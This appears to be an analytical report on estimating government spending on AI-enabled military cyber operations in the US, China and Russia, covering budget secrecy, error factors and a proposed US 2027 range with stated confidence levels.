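| 2025 | 28.6% |
| January–March 2026 | 38.2% |

The 2026 figure covers only one quarter, and Russia seems to have spent unusually heavily at the start of the year. Kluge put first-quarter military spending at 5.9 trillion roubles. SWP (2026), a German research institute, put spending for the first half at 10.7 trillion, which leaves 4.8 trillion for the second quarter. The secret share for the whole year could therefore be lower than 38.2 percent.

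A rising secret share of the budget doesn't necessarily mean more spending on weapons or hacking. The Gaidar Institute found that the Russian government had moved some social spending from the open part of the budget to the secret part, and SIPRI noticed a new line for "Classified social policy" in the 2025 defense budget. Some of the secret spending isn't military. Kluge estimates from the 2026 budget law that the military gets about 85 percent of the secret total.

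Some military spending also falls outside the defense chapter of the budget. Cooper (2026), in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, adds up military spending from across the federal budget. The 2025 budget, as amended that June, had about 13.5 trillion roubles in the "National defence" chapter, but Cooper's military total was about 15.9 trillion. An analyst who used only the chapter would have missed about 2.4 trillion roubles, or 15 percent of the total.

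Russia's budget plans are a poor guide to what it later spends. Cooper put the total for the 2026 plan at 14.9 trillion roubles and warned that the government would probably amend it. By mid-2026, Russia had spent 72 percent of that amount. The government plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defense in 2027, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026).

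Converting roubles to dollars causes the same problem as converting yuan, and the rouble's exchange rate has moved more. Reuters converted the 41.5 trillion roubles in the draft 2025 budget to $443.1 billion. In May 2026 The Moscow Times converted the 31.6 trillion roubles of open spending for 2025 to $442.4 billion. The two sums are almost identical in dollars, though the first is 31 percent larger in roubles.

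Some outlets also convert roubles at a round exchange rate. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Yet Again Increases Military Budget* (2025) reported that 10.85 trillion roubles of the draft defense chapter for 2026 were secret and converted the sum to $108.5 billion, at exactly 100 roubles to the dollar. Cooper gives a rate of about 80 roubles for the second half of 2025, which would make the sum about $136 billion.

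Subtracting the open budget lines from the total works better for Russia than for China, because Russia publishes those lines. But the Russian government has released no detailed figures for actual spending since 2022, and it has also withdrawn procurement data. An analyst can calculate how much of the budget is secret but has few contracts or tenders that show what the money buys.

### Where the chain breaks for AI cyber operations

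There is no published share for cyber operations in either country, and the US share is an unreliable substitute. The Pentagon's $15.1 billion cyber request for 2026 was about 1.4 percent of the $1.09 trillion that CSIS gives for US defense and related spending that year. The same share of SIPRI's total for China would be $4.7 billion. However, most of the US request is for protecting the Pentagon's own very large networks, and there is no reason to expect China or Russia to divide their money in the same way.

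The next calculation uses invented shares above and below the US figure to show how quickly the uncertainty grows. The totals are China's official budget for 2026 and AEI's estimate for 2022.

| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's military spending | $277 billion | $711 billion | 2.6 |
| Share for cyber operations | 0.5% | 3% | 6 |
| AI's share of cyber operations | 5% | 30% | 6 |
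| Result | $69 million | $6.4 billion | 92 |

Even if everyone accepted SIPRI's figure of $336 billion for China's military budget, the estimate would still run from $84 million to $3.0 billion, a 36-fold range. A reliable figure for the AI share would therefore narrow the estimate more than settling the dispute over the budget.

Much of the relevant spending may not be in the military total. Fravel and colleagues leave out intelligence programs because those budgets are secret. Eaglen, whose total is hundreds of billions of dollars higher, lists "China's state-sponsored hacker army" among the costs for which there is no public information. Any estimate that starts from the defense budget also misses China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian agency.

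Russia funds its hackers from more than one budget chapter. The GRU, its military intelligence agency, belongs to the defense ministry, but the domestic security service (FSB) and the foreign intelligence service (SVR) do not. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 40% of Russian budget earmarked for military and police* (2025), the draft budget for 2026 allocated 12.93 trillion roubles to defense, and 16.84 trillion to defense, national security, the police and the secret services combined. The difference is 3.91 trillion roubles, or about $49 billion at 80 roubles to the dollar. Counting only the defense chapter would leave out the FSB and SVR, but adding the whole difference would include ordinary policing.

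Neither chapter includes contractors' own money. If a Chinese security company spends 200 million yuan of its investors' money on an AI tool that finds software flaws, then sells the PLA a license for 2 million yuan, the defense budget contains only the 2 million. The gap can be wider with DeepSeek, which publishes models that anyone can download. A military unit that runs one pays for computers and staff, but none of the training cost has to appear in a government budget.

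## Why secrecy biases estimates up or down, and how to report a range

Secret programs make an analyst's count too low, but the methods analysts use to make up for secrecy often make it too high. These errors can offset each other, so an estimate may come out about right even if every step behind it was wrong. A simple model separates them:

*E* = *T* × *C* × *L* × *D* × *P*

*E* is the estimate, and *T* is true spending, the amount a government commits to AI cyber operations in one year. The other four terms are error factors, and each equals 1 if that error is absent.

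| Factor | Definition | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (*C*) | The share of true spending that appears in the records | Down, because it can't exceed 1 |
| Labelling (*L*) | The amount the analyst classifies as AI cyber work, divided by the amount in the records that really is | Up or down |
| Duplication (*D*) | The amount counted, divided by the same amount with each dollar counted once | Up, because it can't be less than 1 |
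| Price (*P*) | The amount recorded for the work, divided by what the government actually commits to it | Up for contract ceilings, down if the record has only a first installment |

The next table uses invented numbers for an imaginary country that spends exactly $100 million.

| Step | Errors cancel | Errors compound |
|---|---|---|
| True spending | $100 million | $100 million |
| After coverage | × 0.4 = $40 million | × 0.4 = $40 million |
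| After labelling | × 1.5 = $60 million | × 0.5 = $20 million |
| After duplication | × 1.25 = $75 million | × 1 = $20 million |
| After price | × 1.33 = $100 million | × 0.8 = $16 million |

In the first case, the analyst misses most of the spending but gets the right answer by luck. Removing the duplicates would lower the estimate to $80 million and make it less accurate. The analyst should still remove them, but also say which other errors remain.

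In the second case, no single error is larger than a factor of 2.5, but together they reduce the estimate to less than a sixth of true spending. If the analyst knew all the factors, they could divide the $16 million estimate by the product of those factors (0.16) to recover the true $100 million.

In practice the factors are uncertain, and the uncertainty multiplies. Suppose an analyst knows each of the four only to within a factor of two. If all four errors go the same way, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 16. If they are independent, some will offset others, and the typical combined error is about a factor of four. (On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.)

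The correction can't produce an estimate when the labelling factor is zero, as it is for the leaked 2013 exhibits, where the coding rule found no AI cyber work.

The model also works for top-down estimates. If the starting total includes all the relevant spending, coverage is 1, and the labelling factor is the assumed AI share divided by the real one. An analyst who assumes 10 percent when the real share is 4 percent gets an estimate 2.5 times the real figure.

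### The direction of error in each country

The price factor can be large in the United States, where the ceilings of the Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with AI companies were about 100 times the recorded obligations. Adding up ceilings like these would overestimate total spending unless the records covered less than 1 percent of it. Broad AI labels also inflate the figures, since most of the official US total for AI is for data centers that many kinds of users would share.

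Named budget lines, by contrast, produce underestimates because they leave out secret programs and, under the coding rule, tools that officials describe only as "automated". They contain little duplication because each program element gets its own amount.

Chinese tenders miss the most sensitive purchases. In the 2020 notices that Fedasiuk and colleagues studied, the ratio of awards to requests was less than half as high for classified purchases as for public ones. That comparison excludes purchases with no posted notice, so the tenders probably cover an even smaller share of all secret buying.

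The same study also provides a real labelling factor. Its keyword search for AI contracts returned 1.5 times as many as the researchers kept after reading them.

| Source | Main reason it may be too low | Main reason it may be too high | Likely result for AI cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named US budget lines | Secret programs, AI without a label | Congress may cut the request | Too low |
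| US contract ceilings | Classified contracts | Agencies may never use the options | Too high for the listed contracts, unknown for the total |
| Official US AI total | AI inside ordinary software | Data centers and other work unrelated to hacking | Much too high |
| PLA award notices | Sensitive purchases stay offline | "Intelligent" products that contain no AI | Too low, especially for attack and espionage |
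| China's military budget times assumed shares | Civilian intelligence, contractors' own money | High budget estimates, high assumed shares | Depends on the shares |

Top-down figures for China can also be too high because analysts, wary of underestimating a rival, choose the higher value at each step. Expert estimates of China's total military spending already differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. An analyst who doubles the budget, the cyber share and the AI share has multiplied the result by eight. Each choice may be defensible as a precaution, but the result is a worst case and should be labeled as one.

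### Why a US budget and a Chinese tender count don't compare

Cyber Command's 2027 request for its AI project is $138 million, about 20 times the value of the PLA's 29 AI contracts for information and electronic warfare in the 2020 data, which were worth roughly $7 million. This ratio is almost meaningless as a comparison of US and Chinese spending.

The US figure is a request for a full year, while the Chinese one is a rough value for eight months of awards seven years earlier, in a category that covers more than cyber work. Even if an analyst corrected for these differences, the ratio would still depend on how much each government publishes. If the US figure covered 50 percent of true spending and the Chinese one 5 percent, a published ratio of 20 would correspond to a real ratio of 2. A count of tenders is a worse basis for comparison because it doesn't measure spending.

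CSET's comparison matched the periods and the fields of AI, but still warned that readers must allow for the two countries' "vastly different military bureaucracies, defense-industrial bases, and procurement systems". Even comparing suppliers is risky, because missing records make any market look more scattered than it is, and both of these markets appear to be split among many small vendors. If a company has two contracts and each has an independent 10 percent chance of appearing online, the chance of seeing both is 1 percent.

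Shares within each country's records are somewhat safer to compare. For example, universities won a larger share of the contracts in China than in the United States, and that difference doesn't depend on the size of either sample. The comparison would still be misleading if secret contracts went to universities more or less often than public contracts did.

Comparisons between years in the same source are the most reliable. If the four error factors stay the same in both years, dividing the second year's figure by the first cancels them and leaves the true growth. The Pentagon's request for cyberspace activities rose 4.1 percent in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and 36 percent in 2027. The acceleration could be real even if both totals include a lot of spending that isn't for hacking. Likewise, the 12.5 percent rise in the value of the PLA's AI awards from 2023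 to 2024 is useful even if the analyst doesn't know what share of its purchases the PLA posted.

A trend is misleading when one of the factors changes. If coverage rises from 20 to 30 percent while true spending stays flat, the estimate grows by half. For Chinese tenders, analysts can check for this by counting notices for something unrelated to secrecy or AI, such as office printers, in the same periods. If those also rise by half, the PLA is probably posting more of what it buys. For US budgets, analysts can follow the staff and contracts behind a program when its title changes.

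### Incentives to overstate and understate

Agencies that want money have a reason to relabel existing work as AI. Cyber Command's AI project may partly be an example, since MeriTalk also reported that its first $5 million came from operation and maintenance funds.

Agencies also justify their own requests by pointing to rivals. The budget text that Breaking Defense quotes for the AI project includes the warning that "Adversary nations — particularly China — are investing heavily in AI", but the quoted passage contains no figure for that investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee likewise begins its case for its 2027 defense bill with the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lawmakers can push in the same direction without the agency asking them to. According to MeriTalk, Representative Pat Fallon asked at the House hearing on the cyber budget whether Cyber Command's request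 reflected the urgency of the threats.

Spending estimates can become circular evidence. An outside estimate of Chinese spending can help justify a US request, and Chinese officials can then use that request to justify their own. If either figure is too high, the agencies that benefit have little reason to correct it. The threat may still be real, but a budget request that cites China's investment is not independent evidence of how large that investment is.

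Governments also have reasons to understate spending. Units that buy intrusion tools don't want to warn their targets, and a government may want its regular military budget to look modest. The Senate committee complains that the Pentagon's 2027 request moved core priorities into one-time mandatory money, including $43.4 billion for munitions contracts. The committee doesn't accuse the Pentagon of hiding anything, but anyone who read only the regular budget would underestimate the request.

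### Does secrecy mostly hide more?

Many analysts would say that relabelling distorts estimates less than secrecy does, and that true spending is almost certainly higher than any public count. For named budget lines, the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the AI cyber spending within the $138 million project is a fifth of the true US total. The request would overstate that total only if more than four-fifths of the money were for something other than AI. Some relabelling is likely, but that much would be surprising for a project that buys language models and trains staff to use them.

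The leaked 2013 budget supports the view that secrecy biases estimates down, at least for individual programs. An estimate based only on public budget lines would have missed the entire $651.7 million request for GENIE, the NSA's hacking project.

The record is more mixed for secret totals, where a few cases suggest that estimates can err in either direction. Before the leak, outsiders put the CIA's budget far too low but came close for the NSA. The 2007 estimate of the whole intelligence budget from contract data was probably too high.

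People disagree partly because they are discussing different numbers. Secrecy by itself always makes a count of visible money too low. Estimates become too high when analysts add a guess for what they can't see, or treat a contract's ceiling as spending. The fact that secrecy hides spending is a good reason not to treat $138 million as the total, but it does little to justify assuming that half of a classified account is for AI hacking.

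Better evidence could settle how large each error is:

- A declassified or leaked budget with an AI category would reveal coverage directly. If the named lines came to 10 percent of the total, secrecy would plainly matter more than relabelling.
- An audit could trace one AI project's staff, contracts and tasks back to the year before it got its title. If nearly everything was the same, the new label did most of the work.
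- Final obligations, compared with the original requests, would provide the price factor for budget lines.
- For China, a contractor's accounts could list its military sales. Comparing them with the PLA's posted awards to the same company would give coverage for at least that supplier.

### A range for the United States in 2027

The range below covers US military spending on espionage, attack and active defense that uses AI. It leaves out the Pentagon's $12.1 billion request for cybersecurity, most of which is for routine protection of its own systems. If some of that money is for AI, counting it would add $121 million for each 1 percent of the request.

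| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | $138 million | The AI project's request |
| Middle | $667 million | 8 percent of the request for cyberspace operations and research |
| Ceiling | $7.85 billion | Every dollar the records don't assign to something else |

The floor includes only the AI project, because no other line's full amount passes the coding rule. It excludes the 2025 reconciliation act's $250 million for AI, because the command may have committed all of it before 2027 began.

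This is a floor for what the Pentagon has openly requested, and actual spending could be lower. The Senate committee notes that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding. If that happened again in 2027 and officials held the AI project to its 2026 level, the project would get $5 million in new money.

The middle estimate starts from the Pentagon's request of $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations and $633 million for cyber research, or $8.33 billion together. This base includes secret programs, but the analyst has to assume AI's share of it.

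The AI project is 7.7 percent of Cyber Command's public research request. It is 3.4 percent of the command's $4.1 billion for operations, which also pays for expertise in areas such as cloud security and industrial control systems, according to SamSearch's *DoD Proposes $1.5 Trillion Budget with Major Cybersecurity Funding Increase*, a vendor's summary of Pentagon testimony. Both percentages leave out AI spending that isn't labelled as such.

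The middle figure rounds the first percentage to 8%. It assumes that AI takes a smaller share of salaries and running costs than of research, and that unlabelled AI spending makes up the difference. This assumption needs stating because the two errors may not cancel out.

The **ceiling** starts from the same $8.33 billion. Subtracting all of Cyber Command's public research lines in the Department of War's R-1 leaves $6.55 billion. Any part of the command's main program element, 0306250JCY, might use AI, so adding back its $1.3 billion brings the ceiling to $7.85 billion. The command's other five research lines stay out because their titles describe training, headquarters support and shared systems. If they were entirely for AI, the ceiling would rise by 6 percent.

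Actual spending is unlikely to be near this ceiling, because the residual also pays for people, travel and ordinary equipment. The ceiling is still far more useful than one based on the $58.7 billion in the Classified Programs rows, which is more than 400 times the floor and nearly three times everything the Pentagon counts as cyberspace activity.

The ceiling could be too low because the Pentagon's cyber total may exclude some espionage money in the intelligence accounts. No public figure sets an upper limit on that money.

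### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they are in the middle estimate.

| Assumption | Values tested | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of operations and research | 3.4% to 20% | $0.28–1.67 billion |
| AI espionage money outside the cyber total | None to $500 million | $0.67–1.17 billion |
| Reconciliation money for AI committed in 2027 | None to $250 million | $0.67–0.92 billion |
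| AI's share of routine cybersecurity | 0% to 2% | $0.67–0.91 billion |
| Part of the request that Congress provides | 92% to 100% | $0.61–0.67 billion |

AI's share of operations and research affects the estimate most by far. Its low value comes from the AI project's share of Cyber Command's operations money. The high value is a judgment, and would mean that one dollar in five goes to AI in a budget that also pays for teams, training and sensors. The $500 million for espionage is half of what GENIE would cost in 2027 if it had kept its 2013 share of the national intelligence budget. The 92 percent is the share of its 2026 request that the Military Intelligence Program received.

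An analyst with a week to improve the estimate should therefore spend it looking for evidence of the AI share, such as a price inside a cyber weapons project. Working out exactly how much Congress will cut from the request would change the estimate very little.

The average of the floor and the ceiling is a bad middle figure. It comes to about $4.0 billion, which would mean 48 percent of all the money for cyber operations and research goes to AI. The ceiling is high because the records are vague, so averaging raises the estimate without evidence of more spending.

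### A model statement of confidence

A reader who sees only "$138 million to $7.85 billion" will reasonably ask what the analyst believes. A short statement can answer that and give separate levels of confidence for claims with different evidence:

The Pentagon has openly requested $138 million for AI cyber operations in fiscal 2027 (high confidence). If Congress funds that request, actual US military spending will probably be higher, because other cyber programs are likely to use AI without labeling it separately (moderate confidence). Our central estimate is $0.7 billion, with about a 70 percent chance that the true figure is between $0.3 billion and $1.7 billion (low confidence). This estimate assumes AI accounts for 8 percent of the request for cyberspace operations and research, and each percentage point changes it by $83 million. The highest figure consistent with the records is $7.85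 billion, which would require nearly all of the undescribed money to be for AI. These figures are based on budget requests available on December 5, 2026, and exclude routine cybersecurity and any intelligence spending outside the Pentagon's cyber total. An official figure for AI's share of cyber spending would change them most.

The 70 percent is the analyst's judgment, and writing it down lets others check later whether the analyst's 70 percent ranges contain the true figure about seven times in ten. A figure like "$667 million" is fine in a worksheet, where it helps readers repeat the calculation, but it is better rounded in a conclusion because it suggests precision that a guessed percentage can't support.

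The statement should also give the floor and the central estimate separately, so that if a newspaper prints only one number, readers can tell whether it comes from a document or an assumption.

### Why money is a poor measure of capability

Even a good estimate of spending would be a poor guide to how well a military can use AI to hack, partly because capable models are cheap. US agencies can get commercial models through one-dollar offers, and a Chinese unit can download DeepSeek without paying for its training. Cyber Command's AI project is partly a search for existing commercial products.

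Prices are also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full study for the research group Epoch AI, gives the same trend as a fall of about 47 percent every quarter.

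The rate varies a lot by task. In January 2025, a 75 percent score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen only to about 0.6 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower general rate of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

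None of these benchmarks measures hacking, so the price of finding a software flaw could be falling faster or slower. They also track the cost of a fixed level of performance. A military that always wants the newest model may not see its bill fall at all, because it keeps moving to a more capable and more expensive one.

Even so, when prices are falling, an analyst shouldn't read a planned budget cut as a plan to use less AI. Cyber Command plans to cut the AI project to $47 million by 2030, about a third of the 2027 request. If all the money bought model use and prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the 2030 budget would buy roughly 750 times as much work as the 2027 request, at today's level of performance. If prices fell fivefold a year, it would buy about 43 times as much. It is far from certain that either trend will last three more years.

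But most of a cyber unit's money doesn't go to AI models. Suppose a unit spends $10 million a year, with $2 million for AI models and $8 million for staff, access to networks and data. After a 13-fold price cut, the same model use costs about $154,000, and the unit's total spending falls by only 18 percent. If the unit keeps spending $2 million on models, it can run them 13 times as much, but it won't find 13 times as many useful targets unless its people can also check the results and get into the networks.

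The head of U.S. Cyber Command publicly praised the "dedication, expertise, and sheer stamina" of the staff who supported Operation Absolute Resolve in Venezuela. Commanders have good reason to do this, so it is weak evidence of what determined the outcome. The NSA's GENIE program is a more specific example. In 2011 the agency had too few operators and fully used only 12 percent of the machines it could reach, so more access would not have helped much without more people or better automation.

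AI could ease that kind of shortage at little cost, and some important changes barely show up in a budget. Cyber Command created a chief of AI position and appointed Brigadier General Reid Novotny to it. The salary is tiny compared with $138 million, but the chief may help decide whether the command's teams use the tools it buys.
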